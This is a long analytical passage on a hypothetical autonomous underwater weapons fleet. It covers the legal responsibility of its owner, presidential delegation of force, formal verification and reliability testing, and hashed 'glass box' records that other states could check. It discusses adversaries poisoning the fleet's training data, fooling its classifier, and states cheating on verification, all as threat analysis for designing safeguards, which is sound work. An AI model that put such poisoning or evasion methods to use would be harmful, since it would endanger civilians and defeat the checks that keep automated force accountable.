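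Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, favours the stricter reading. The UN Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and force cannot be necessary to answer an attack that never happened. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice called the necessity requirement "strict and objective". Leys adds that mistaken self-defence has little support in precedent or scholarship.

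The main evidence for the rival view is the reaction to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for an attack based on a factual mistake, and several other governments, including those of Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic, the legal scholar who has studied the question most closely, tentatively accepts such a mistake as an excuse when people must react without time to deliberate. There is so little state practice that either view could prevail.

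Milanovic's condition is hard to apply to an automated system. The law might make allowances for the crew of the *Vincennes* because they had only minutes to act, but the fleet's designers had years. The fleet's mistake is therefore excusable only if the state took reasonable care in building, testing and deploying the fleet.

Leys expects AI to push the law toward objective tests. Investigators can ask an officer what she thought she saw, but they may not get an answer they can understand from a complex model. A state claiming self-defence must prove the facts, so it would also have good reason to keep records of what its sensors detected. Some weapons destroy those records. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, dives into the radar it attacks, so its data are lost unless it has sent them elsewhere.

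### Two warships in innocent passage

Deeks analyzes how the law would apply to the underwater fleet. In the first scenario, the fleet sinks the two warships because its AI malfunctions. Under strict liability, the fleet's owner has plainly broken the law. Under the reasonableness standard, the answer depends on what people did beforehand. The developers may have used too little training data, or the testers may have misread their results. Someone may have made the fleet too sensitive to threats, or sent it into waters it was not suited to.

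The owner would have to show that it had been careful. Deeks notes that the developers might never find out why the fleet made its mistake. Without that explanation, the owner would have trouble proving that the mistake was reasonable. Even if it succeeded, it might still owe compensation, though lawyers dispute this. Deeks also thinks a reasonable state would switch the fleet off and retest it. If the owner left the fleet on, a second sinking would be much harder to excuse.

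Warships are lawful targets in wartime, so the sinking would not necessarily break the rules on how states fight, but using force at all might still be wrong.

Leys suggests that both governments might prefer to settle such a case through what the law professor Rebecca Crootof calls "war torts", under which a state pays for the harm without accepting moral blame. This could help leaders avoid war. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" commander had done it by mistake. Leaders could blame a technical fault in the same way.

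Deeks is less hopeful. In a brief for *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a set of recommendations from an Australian research project, Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error. There is no real case yet that could settle who is right. Much probably depends on whether the victim believes the explanation, because a state that attacked on purpose could also blame its software. An owner's account should be more believable if it pays compensation and switches off its fleet, because it gives up something valuable by doing so.

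### A cruise ship and poisoned data

In Deeks's second scenario, an adversary secretly alters the fleet's training data so that the fleet will detect threats where there are none. The adversary knows that the fleet may then fire on harmless objects, but does not necessarily want it to. The fleet misidentifies a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers under a third country's flag as a warship about to attack. It fires missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on that country's territory.

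The owner's responsibility depends partly on when the poisoning happened. If it happened before the owner finished testing, the owner is probably responsible, provided that a reasonable state would have protected its data and run tests that exposed the problem. If the adversary hacked the fleet after the tests, the owner has a better case that it isn't responsible, but must still show that its security was reasonable.

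Few lawyers would call the poisoning itself a use of force. But if the adversary could foresee that the fleet would launch missiles, there is a good argument that the adversary caused an unlawful attack on the third country. If it could not foresee the launch, it has probably still broken the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, with the fleet's owner as the victim.

The third country may be tempted to strike back. If it believes that poisoned data caused the attack, it has no need to use force in self-defence. The owner should therefore contact it immediately, and may have to show it forensic evidence from the fleet. Sharing that evidence is a serious risk for a navy, because others could use it to learn how to defeat the fleet.

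The owner might also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to obey the law. A storm that blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace is a typical example. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation, or if the state had accepted the risk.

*Force majeure* will usually not excuse foreseeable failures. Engineers know that AI systems are brittle and that attackers can poison their data, so a state that arms such a system has arguably accepted a risk it could have avoided by leaving the system off. Some lawyers might still allow the excuse for a hack that defeated good security after careful testing, but it covers fewer failures as knowledge of them spreads. Deeks thinks that a battle between two uncrewed fleets, like the one that began with sonar and jamming,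 might have counted as *force majeure* in 2015, when such encounters were rare, but would not now.

An owner could go further and deny that the attack was its own act. Leys expects states to find this argument attractive, whether or not it is correct, because they could then say they never used force. The argument is fairly plausible if a hacker has taken control of the fleet. It is much less plausible for an ordinary malfunction. A state is responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders, so it would be odd if it could disown a weapon it built and switched on.

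### Deeks's stricter standard

Deeks proposes that states hold themselves to more than ordinary care when an AI system can start a use of force. This would include checks before deployment, such as trying to hack the system and testing it against an adversary's system. Deeks says states could either agree that reasonable care already requires these checks or adopt a higher standard, which Deeks calls "abundance of caution". Some areas of international law already take a similar approach to hazards that scientists do not fully understand.

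Either version would change the results. The owner would probably be responsible for the two warships, because thorough testing should have exposed the error. It would probably be responsible for the cruise ship too, unless the owner had very strong cybersecurity and a reasonable state would not have foreseen such a skilled attack.

This is a proposal, not existing law. One advantage over strict liability is that a very careful state could still defend itself against liability after an accident, which gives it a reason to keep good records of its testing. But most of those records would be secret, so the victim might have to take that state's word for how careful it had been. Deeks also hopes that if states agree on the rules in advance, victims will react more predictably and fewer accidents will grow into wars.

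### Whether a president may delegate to a machine

A state can comply with international law and still break its own rules about who may start hostilities. In the UVA Law interview, Deeks asks whether secret delegations of the power to use force are constitutional, and whether Congress may limit them or at least require the president to report them. An automated defence raises the same questions.

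Most countries that require their legislature to approve military action make an exception for sudden attacks (Deeks 2020, *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*). The German government normally needs parliament's approval before it uses forces abroad for purposes other than defence. It may act alone when danger is imminent, but must then seek approval promptly. The US executive branch claims much wider freedom, holding that it needs prior approval only for operations large enough to be "war in a constitutional sense". An American president who switched on the underwater fleet would therefore probably claim to be using a power the office already has.

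It is harder to say whether the president may delegate that power to a machine. If the trigger is simple and fixed, such as a missile on course for the capital, the president has arguably made the decision in advance and the machine only carries it out. Using a learned model to judge whether two ships are about to attack looks much more like delegation, because the model exercises something like discretion and the president may not know what behavior it will classify as an imminent attack.

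*(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, a study of how presidents delegate to officials, lists several drawbacks. Delegation makes political accountability less clear, and the official may not do what the president intended. Junior officials are usually less aware of the full range of foreign policy concerns. When authority passes below the secretary of defence, control of war moves from civilians to the military.

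The harm to foreign policy is greater with a machine, because it does not adjust to the latest talks unless someone changes its settings. According to the study, Congress and even presidents are also not fully aware of the delegations already in force. A new president could inherit an active trigger without knowing about it.

A legislature cannot vote in the seconds before a machine fires, and it has limited power afterwards. Deeks points out that legislators find it hard to vote against a war once troops are fighting. American law requires the military to report certain risky cyber operations to Congress within 48 hours, but two automated systems could escalate a conflict a long way in that time.

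Legislators therefore have the most influence before anyone switches the system on. In 2018 Congress authorised the military to respond in cyberspace to systematic campaigns of attack by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. An autonomous system relying on that law would be limited by having to identify its attacker first, but another state might be tempted to forge an attack from one of the four. A legislature can set such limits only on systems it knows about, and Congress struggled for months to see the classified policy on approving offensive cyber operations.

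Automation could also bring more people into the decision. Deeks thinks that because people write the algorithms in advance, diplomats and civilian lawyers might gain a say in how they work, though the armed forces would probably resist. In the Australian collection, Deeks asks leaders to give clear instructions on whether and when anyone may delegate the use of force to a machine. In the same collection, the sociologist Jenny Davis recommends that states prohibit machines from making decisions to resort to force and leave those decisions to senior officers and intelligence specialists.

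### Leaders who feel relieved of responsibility

Leaders may not feel responsible for a war, whatever their legal responsibility. Erskine calls this the risk of "misplaced responsibility". Leaders who rely on decision-support systems may come to believe that the software can bear responsibility in their place, and starting a war may then seem more permissible. Erskine's brief is about software that advises, but the Australian National University's announcement of a talk by Erskine raises a similar worry about automated systems. People may feel that machines have displaced them as decision-makers, and so abdicate their own responsibility.

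Erskine argues that these systems cannot be responsible because they lack understanding, self-reflection and judgement. In Erskine's view, responsibility stays with political and military leaders and the executive and legislative bodies involved, and states should declare this explicitly.

Leaders may accept a risk of attack from preset triggers that they would reject if they had to order the attack themselves. This is a prediction about their behavior, but a plausible one. After an attack, the engineer can say that the fleet met its specification, the admiral that it had passed its tests, and the president that a predecessor approved the policy, and none of them has ordered the attack. A minister who would never order the navy to sink a ship that was probably harmless might still approve a fleet with a 1% chance each year of doing so, because no particular ship or crew comes to mind.

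A declaration that leaders remain responsible may do little to change this. It would probably help more if the fleet switched itself off every few months unless a named minister signed an order to keep it running, and the order stated the estimated chance that the fleet would sink a harmless ship before the next signature.

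## What a state would have to verify before switching such a system on

A minister who signs an order stating the chance that the fleet will sink a harmless ship should ask where the figure came from. It depends on four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence:

1. The rule is the right rule. If the fleet fires exactly when its written conditions hold, the state will accept the results. Lawyers, diplomats and people who know the neighbour's navy have to judge this.
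2. The software follows the rule. Engineers can prove this mathematically, at least for code that people wrote.
3. The sensors and learned models report what is really there. Engineers can measure this in trials where they already know the right answer.
4. The whole system behaves acceptably against an adversary who studies it and adapts. The best available evidence is that skilled people have tried to defeat it and failed.

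Engineers distinguish verification, which checks software against its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification suits the conditions the system will operate in. A system can pass one and fail the other. The Patriot system that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile by applying its criteria as written, but the criteria were too broad.

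### A rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. One rule for the underwater fleet might be:

□ (*fire* → (*attack confirmed* ∧ *authority active* ∧ ¬*recall received*))

The box means "always", the arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, the fleet fires only if it has confirmed an attack, its authority to act is in force, and no recall has arrived.

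To prove that the software follows this rule, engineers can use a model checker, a program that checks every state the software can reach for one that breaks the rule. Ordinary tests cover only the sequences of events that someone tries. Suppose the software checks for a recall, takes a twentieth of a second to arm the missile, and then launches. A recall that arrives while the missile is arming has no effect. Testers who send recalls at random moments in the hour before a launch will hit this gap about once in 72,000 tries. A model checker would find the gap and print the sequence of events that leads to it.

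The proof covers less than the words in the rule suggest, because each term stands for a value in the computer's memory. *Attack confirmed* is true whenever the classifier sets it to true. If the classifier mistakes a ship in innocent passage for an attacker, the fleet can sink the ship without breaking the rule. *Recall received* stays false if a recall message never arrives. A fleet that never fires also follows the rule.

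Better proof methods would not be enough to show that the fleet fires only during a real attack. Engineers would first have to define an attack exactly in terms of sonar and radar readings, and if they could do that, they would not need a classifier. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the general point that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product itself in the real world.

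The rule is still worth proving, because a proof would rule out a launch after a recall has reached the software or after the fleet's authority has lapsed. Either launch could start a war without the state's authorization.

### The laws of war as formulas

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known early attempt to build legal rules into a weapon. His "ethical governor", described in a 2009 book, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It blocks any attack that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when its forces may fire. In one test case, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor's problem is fairly well defined because people have already decided that there is a war, who the enemy is, and where the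 drone may attack.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a newer project, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that scores a weapon before anyone uses it. The researchers break the claim that the weapon acts ethically into smaller claims until each one matches something they can observe, then run many simulated variants of a mission. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mark improvements on that minimum, and optional letters mark ethical abilities beyond the law. One of these letters covers assurance about *jus ad bellum*, whether the war itself is justified. Treating that question as optional is reasonable for a drone in a war its government has already chosen, but it is the main question for the underwater fleet.

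In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers write the legal rules as formulas. Under one of these, an attack is proportionate if the expected harm to civilians, divided by the expected military advantage, is no more than a limit *p*. One part of their proposed system applies the formulas, and engineers would check it formally. Another part, which may use neural networks, supplies the numbers, and engineers would check it statistically.

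Human annotators rate possible outcomes for military advantage, civilian lives and other values, and a model learns to predict their ratings. Two navies could both prove that their software follows the formula and still get opposite results for the same attack, because their annotators rated it differently. Suppose *p*, the limit on the ratio of harm to advantage, is 0.5 and an attack has a harm rating of 30. If one navy's annotators rate its advantage at 80, the ratio is 0.375 and the attack is legal under the formula. If the other navy's annotators rate it at 40, the ratio is 0.75 and the attack is illegal.

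A formula can also be wrong. Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the laws of war, requires an attacker choosing between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Kwik and colleagues' formula selects target *x* if the two targets offer similar advantage and attacking *x* would cause less harm. Otherwise it selects *y*. If the advantages differ, it therefore selects *y* however many civilians would die, and swapping the labels changes which target is selected. The error is easy to fix, and their paper is a sketch rather than a weapon design. But a programmer who copied the formula exactly could prove that the software matched it, and the proof would not reveal the error.

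Neither project formalises the decision to begin hostilities. "Military advantage" makes sense only once a war has aims, so a trigger for starting one would need formulas for what counts as an armed attack and for when no peaceful alternative exists. These are at least as hard to write as a formula for military advantage.

Even with a perfect formula, a state could not finish the legal work in advance. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify that a target is lawful applies to the particular object the weapon selects. An operator who activates an autonomous weapon has chosen only a category of target, and the weapon later finds an object that matches it, so Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully discharge the duty at activation. The argument is about wars already under way, but a preset trigger has the same problem. When the minister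 signs the order, there are no warships to check, so the state can verify only that the fleet is good at recognising attacks.

### Proofs about learned models

Engineers can prove some properties of neural networks too. In 2017 researchers at Stanford studied a family of small networks for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each network took five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. The researchers proved, for instance, that if another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, the network would not advise that all was clear. The proof was possible because "straight ahead and approaching" is easy to express in those five numbers.

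A network that reads sonar recordings or camera images takes thousands of numbers as input, and nobody can define "this ship is about to attack" in terms of those numbers. Engineers therefore prove something weaker. They take a recording that the network classifies correctly and prove that the classification stays the same even if every reading in it changes by up to, say, 1%. This protects against sensor noise and small deliberate tampering. The proof covers only recordings nearly identical to the original, so it provides no assurance about a type of ship that nobody recorded, or a familiar ship doing something new.

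The tools have improved a great deal, and by 2025 they could handle some image networks with millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Faster tools let engineers check more recordings and larger changes, but someone still has to specify the right answer for each recording.

For large language models, engineers depend mostly on testing and monitoring. Tests can miss a lot, as Payne's games without a deadline did with GPT-5.2.

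The most practical approach at present is probably run-time assurance, which puts a small program, simple enough to prove correct, around a model that nobody can prove much about. When the model classifies an event as an attack, the program checks the authority, the clock and the recall channel before it releases a missile. This limits the damage from a wrong classification but does not make the classification more accurate.

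### Years without a false firing

Since nobody can prove that the classifier is right, a state has to estimate how often it is wrong. If the chance of a false firing is *p* per year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if the fleet runs for *n* years without a false firing, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per year. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same formula to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out only a risk above about 3%.

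To show that the fleet fires falsely less than once in 1,000 years, a state needs about 3,000 years of operation without a false firing. The stricter limit of once in 10,000 years, which followed from how little the fleet adds to deterrence, would take about 30,000 years. Adding vehicles does not shorten the test, because the limit applies to the whole fleet, so fifty vehicles at sea for a year provide one fleet-year of evidence. The state could verify the 1,000-year limit in ten years if it built and operated 300 complete fleets.

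Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA for systems such as flight controls. Suppose a system is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli call software "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in ten million hours. The looser limit for the fleet, one false firing in 1,000 years, is about one in nine million hours, which falls just short of that category. The stricter limit is well inside it.

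Short trials can still expose a bad system. If the fleet would fire falsely once a year on average, three years of trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one false firing. The navy could run these trials safely at sea by connecting the trigger to a log instead of the missiles. But ten years of trials without a false firing would show only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year, which is 300 times the looser limit.

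Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer knows only that a system has run for a time *t* without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *s* without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After ten years without a failure, the fleet would have a 50% chance of another ten and only a 20% chance of another forty. This is too pessimistic, because a navy would know something else about its own fleet, but they argue that any greater confidence has to come from other evidence. They found that a good development method or a record of successful earlier products adds only a little confidence.

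Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the common faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. No trial of the fleet would find faults like these. Each repair may introduce a new fault, and a retrained classifier is in effect a new classifier. The state therefore cannot simply add the years the old version ran without error to those of the new version.

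Having three teams write separate versions of the software, and letting the fleet fire only when two agree, would not reduce the testing a state has to do. Showing that the versions rarely fail together would take as much testing as showing that a single version rarely fails. If each version failed once in a million uses and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli reject this argument because the failures are not independent. Different programmers tend to find the same cases hard. In an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

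### Counting encounters instead of years

Testing looks much more practical if engineers count encounters instead of years. Suppose 200 foreign warships pass the coast each year. One false firing in 1,000 years is then one in 200,000 encounters. To verify that rate, engineers need about 600,000 encounters without a mistake, which a simulator might run in a few days.

Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning for some slow systems. They calculate that testers could establish ultrareliability in about 16 months if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that slow systems usually take longer than that to process each input, and that someone must also check whether each answer is right.

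The larger problem for the fleet is that simulated encounters measure the error rate only on simulated ships. If no captain in the simulator ever tests a targeting radar during innocent passage, 600,000 successes provide no evidence about what the fleet would do when a real captain tests one. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that engineers cannot test a program in one environment to calculate its reliability in another. The fleet's most important environment is a crisis, with more warships, more jamming and tenser crews than in any year of quiet trials.

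The same formula applies to missed attacks, where the required number of tests is easier to reach. If the fleet detects all of 300 staged attacks, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks like those. But the navy's own officers would stage them, and the neighbour may attack differently.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) describes a theory meant to support stronger claims than tests alone allow, starting from confidence that a program has no faults at all. If reviewers are justifiably 99% confident of this, the chance that a fault will ever cause a failure is at most 1%, however long the program runs. By comparison, a fleet that fires falsely once in 1,000 years on average has about a 4% chance of doing so within forty years. Reviewers might reasonably have that much confidence in the short program that checks for authority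 and recall, but not in the classifier, which its designers expect to make some mistakes.

Bishop, a software safety researcher at City University London, argues that engineers assessing a system's safety can also count safeguards outside the software and people's correction of faults that appear in use. The outside safeguards would help the fleet, but correction would help much less, because the first fault to appear might already have started a war.

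### Parnas and missile defence

All these calculations assume that the rate of false firing is fixed. An adversary can change it by searching for inputs that make the system fail. If one pattern of sonar noise in a billion makes the fleet fire, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a hostile state that finds the pattern can use it whenever it likes.

The longest public argument about this problem concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on the system's computers. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why. He had worked on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons research in general, but he did not believe that anyone could have good reason to trust this software.

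Parnas argued that programmers would have to base the specification on assumptions about how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, and that the enemy could change some of that behaviour on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions either, since that would require a large nuclear attack. He wrote that for this reason "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

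A nuclear war would also be over before programmers could repair the system's software. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable through use. The armed forces flew programmers to navy ships by helicopter to fix errors, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

Parnas did not expect mathematical proof to help. The proofs he had seen were for programs well under 500 lines long, whereas missile defence would need a larger program than anyone had ever written. This objection has been much weaker since 2009, when an Australian team published a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. But Parnas also objected that a proof means little if nobody can write a trustworthy specification, and proving larger programs correct does not solve that problem.

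The rest of the panel disagreed. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology that could be developed within several years, provided that the Pentagon designed the weapons and the software together. The group preferred a loosely coordinated system, in which each part could do most of its work alone. Engineers could then test small parts and infer how the whole would perform. The group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they stopped enough warheads to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed.

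John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was harsher, accusing the critics in a draft letter of speaking beyond their competence to support the campaign against the programme (McCarthy, 1985). A draft reply among his files nevertheless contains the concession that success might require new ways of testing programs.

*“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer 2002), a guide to teaching the dispute, describes a public debate at MIT between Parnas and members of the panel. Bowyer summarises it, with some simplification, as one side saying "We can't test it" and the other replying "We can build it". When the panel's chairman cited the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software that worked, Parnas answered that NASA could postpone a launch, but a president could not ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war. Bowyer concludes that Parnas was essentially right on the technical question and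 that the panel's reply did not refute his argument. That seems fair, although a system that nobody can fully test may still be worth having if its failures do little harm.

Parnas's case is weaker against the underwater fleet than against the missile defence system in two respects. The fleet is much smaller, and its engineers would have years of uneventful operation in which to find faults. But the group's best reply to Parnas does not apply to the fleet. A shield that stops half of the incoming warheads saves many lives, and the warheads it misses would have landed anyway. If half of the ships the fleet sinks are the wrong targets, its own country has started those attacks.

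The argument from small parts is also weaker for the fleet, because it works only if the parts do not affect one another in ways the tests left out. The two countries' fleets did affect each other in such ways when they met.

### Checks before activation

The extra checks that Deeks proposes for a system that can start a use of force fit these difficulties fairly well. The first is very high confidence in the system's performance. Deeks gives no figure, and any figure would need a failure rate as well as a confidence level. To be 99% confident that the fleet fires falsely less than once in ten years, a state needs 46 years without a false firing. To be equally confident that it does so less than once in 1,000 years, the state needs 4,600 years. A contractor who reports "99% confidence" without the rate could mean either. This check catches ordinary sensor and classifier errors in conditions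 like those of the trials.

Deeks also wants friendly experts to try to hack the system by forging activation messages, stealing codes, poisoning training data, and using sounds or radar signals to fool the classifier. If they fail, the system may still have weaknesses that they lacked the skill or time to find. The navy could check how thorough they are by planting weaknesses without telling them. If they find only six out of ten, they have probably missed some real ones too.

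Deeks suggests that the state or an ally could build a stand-in for the rival system. Trials against it would catch the kind of escalation that began with sonar and jamming. The stand-in will not follow the real neighbour's rules, because those are secret. Engineers can partly get around this by letting the stand-in choose any action at each step and searching for the shortest path from a harmless act to a missile launch. If their own fleet follows 20 fixed rules, a computer can search every path almost instantly. The search would have found that jamming leads to warning shots, and the engineers could then have asked whether they wanted that. If the fleet uses a learned model to choose its replies, they can only sample the paths.

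None of these checks would catch an error the designers and testers share, such as a belief that any ship with its radar off is preparing to attack. To catch it, the state would need reviewers from outside the navy, preferably including someone who knows how the neighbour's crews normally behave.

The reviewers could write two lists, one of harmless events that would satisfy the trigger and one of attacks that would not. A ship with a broken rudder and a failed radio might go on the first list, and a slow approach by an armed merchant ship on the second. The designers would then have to answer each case. Foreign reviewers might find more cases, but the state would have to reveal its trigger to them.

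The reviewers also need the power to keep the system switched off, which the Army's testers did not have with the Patriot.

### Limits built into the design

Some errors will get past every check, so the design also has to limit what a mistaken fleet can do.

| Limit | Error it catches | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time, after which the fleet switches itself off | Assumptions that were true at activation but no longer are, such as who governs the neighbour | It may run out just before an attack, or officials may renew it without thinking |
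| Bounded area, outside which the fleet cannot fire | Attacks on distant targets because of a bad classification or poisoned data | An adversary can falsify the navigation signals, or attack from outside the boundary |
| Graded response, with warnings before missiles | Mistaking a harmless ship for an attacker, if the ship would respond to a warning | The warning alerts a real attacker and may provoke another automated system |
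| Recall | A false alarm that people recognise in time | The message may not arrive, or an adversary may forge one |

In Deeks's case of the poisoned training data, the fleet fired at a cruise ship and at a naval operations centre on another country's territory. A boundary at the edge of the territorial sea would have protected the operations centre however badly the classifier had gone wrong, but not the cruise ship if it was inside the boundary.

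A graded response catches errors by collecting more evidence. Suppose that 90% of attackers ignore a radio warning and only 5% of harmless ships do. An attacker is then 18 times as likely as a harmless ship to ignore the warning, so silence may be enough to take weak evidence over the threshold. But harmless crews may not hear the warning. The pilot of Iran Air Flight 655 was probably not listening to the distress frequency. If half of all harmless crews never hear the warning, about 53% of harmless ships will seem to ignore it, and an attacker will be less than twice as likely to stay silent as a harmless ship. Designers who assume that everyone hears the warning would greatly overestimate the danger.

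An underwater fleet is harder to recall than most weapons because seawater blocks ordinary radio. Very low frequency signals reach a few tens of metres down but carry little information, and a deeper vehicle has to trail an aerial or come up to receive a signal. After a launch, a recall works only if the missile can receive the order and turn away or destroy itself.

The designers could instead replace *no recall received* in the rule with *permission received within the last hour*. The fleet would then hold fire if the message did not arrive. An engineer can prove that the software obeys this version too, along with the expiry time and the boundary, because these limits depend on clocks, positions and codes rather than on anyone's intentions. Perimeter's designers treated lost contact as a sign of war, but the fleet's owner risks less by holding fire, since its government would probably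 survive to order a counter-attack.

If the fleet needs a permission signal to attack, an adversary can disarm it by jamming that signal. A vehicle that comes up every hour to listen for the signal is also easier to find and sink.

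## How other states could check, and what governments have agreed

A navy's tests and built-in limits may reassure its own government, but the neighbour whose ships pass the coast can't see them. The neighbour wants to know whether the underwater fleet can fire without an order, and what would make it fire. If the neighbour can't find out, it will probably assume the worst, and it may build a fleet of its own.

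### What an inspection would miss

Nuclear inspectors usually have something physical to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who describe the case, know of no comparable measurement for an AI system.

In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) points out that a remotely operated vehicle and an autonomous one can be the same machine running different software. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive, partly because it could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Even if they allowed an inspection and it found no autonomous mode, they could upload a version with one as soon as the inspectors left. The inspectors would also have to show that no hidden command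 in the program switches on such a mode, which Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, called "virtually impossible".

Even full access might not be enough to check a learned trigger. If the fleet's own engineers can't state exactly what their model will classify as an attack, inspectors with a week and a copy of the code won't be able to either.

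A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give these up soon.

Gubrud and Altmann expected that a state would have to test powerful autonomous weapons on a large scale, which would be hard to hide. This is probably true of a swarm of attack drones but less true of a preset trigger, because a navy can test a trigger at sea with the missiles disconnected, and the test looks like an ordinary patrol to outside observers.

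### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks after they happen. A treaty would require a human to order each attack by an uncrewed weapon, and an international organisation would examine the evidence. In Altmann's later version, the process has five steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon records when it fired. Both records stay with the state that owns the weapon.
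2. A device at the station computes a hash of its record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code. The device stores the code with the time of the command.
3. The station sends the code to a similar device on the weapon, which stores it along with a hash of the weapon's own record. This shows that the two were in contact.
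4. Inspectors periodically collect the codes, which reveal nothing useful about the operation.
5. Months later, when the details no longer affect the fighting, the organisation asks for the original records of some attacks and computes the hashes again. If they match, nobody has altered the records. The command must also have come before the shot.

The devices are called "glass boxes" because their design would be public. Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record remote attacks.

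Random checks could work well during a long war. If a state made 2,000 attacks and 5% of them were autonomous, a random sample of 60 attack records would include at least one autonomous attack about 95% of the time. The organisation could also demand records after suspicious events, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm splitting into more groups than the available operators could control.

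A matching hash shows only that a record has not changed since the device computed the hash. If a state fabricated the video before then, the hashes would still match. A state could also fire from a vehicle it had never registered. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study systematically how states could cheat.

The records might also show that an operator approved everything the machine proposed. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. Investigators could use the approval times to check partly whether the operator judged the targets, because someone who approved each one half a second after it appeared probably did not.

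Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming projectiles if they protect people, humans would react too slowly, and a human supervises. A frigate's close-in gun could qualify, but the underwater fleet could not, because it fires at ships. To comply with the treaty, the fleet's vehicles would have to wait for an operator's command.

### When the record is of the first shot

Altmann expects months to pass, though probably not much more than a year, before anyone examines the records. If the fleet sinks two warships and the neighbour retaliates the same evening, the investigation will come far too late. The prospect of exposure may still discourage a government from cheating, but not if it expects to win quickly and cares little about its reputation afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann claimed only that their measures would be sufficient for weapons aimed at people and "nonstrategic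 military targets". They wrote that states might need stronger measures for strategic issues.

Sampling also helps less, because a state could use its automatic trigger once, to start the war, and have officers order the next 2,000 attacks. A random sample of 60 records would include the first launch only about 3% of the time. Investigators would certainly ask for that record, but by then the two states would have been at war for months.

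The delay protects a state that is already fighting, but a state whose fleet has fired by mistake wants to show its neighbour within hours that nobody ordered the attack. Altmann suggests that even without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm that a recording is authentic. The neighbour would then have some reason to believe that the state had not fabricated its evidence after the attack.

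But a record with no human command in it does not prove an accident, because the owner could have lowered the threshold the week before, hoping for an incident. To address this, the owner could deposit a hash of the fleet's settings with the intermediary before activating it, and disclose the settings after an incident. To keep the neighbour from working out the settings beforehand, the owner would need to add a long random number to them before computing the hash. Otherwise the neighbour could try every possible value, since a threshold between 0 and 100 has only 101. Even then, the hash would not prove that the vehicles were running those settings.

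Fujimoto and Benz cite another problem, raised by the researcher Chris Meserole. Governments usually resolve misunderstandings by discussing evidence until they agree on an explanation, but the owner of an AI system that failed may be unable to explain the failure convincingly or guarantee that it won't happen again. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that states must set up ways to communicate about such failures before they deploy the weapons.

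### What states could tell each other beforehand

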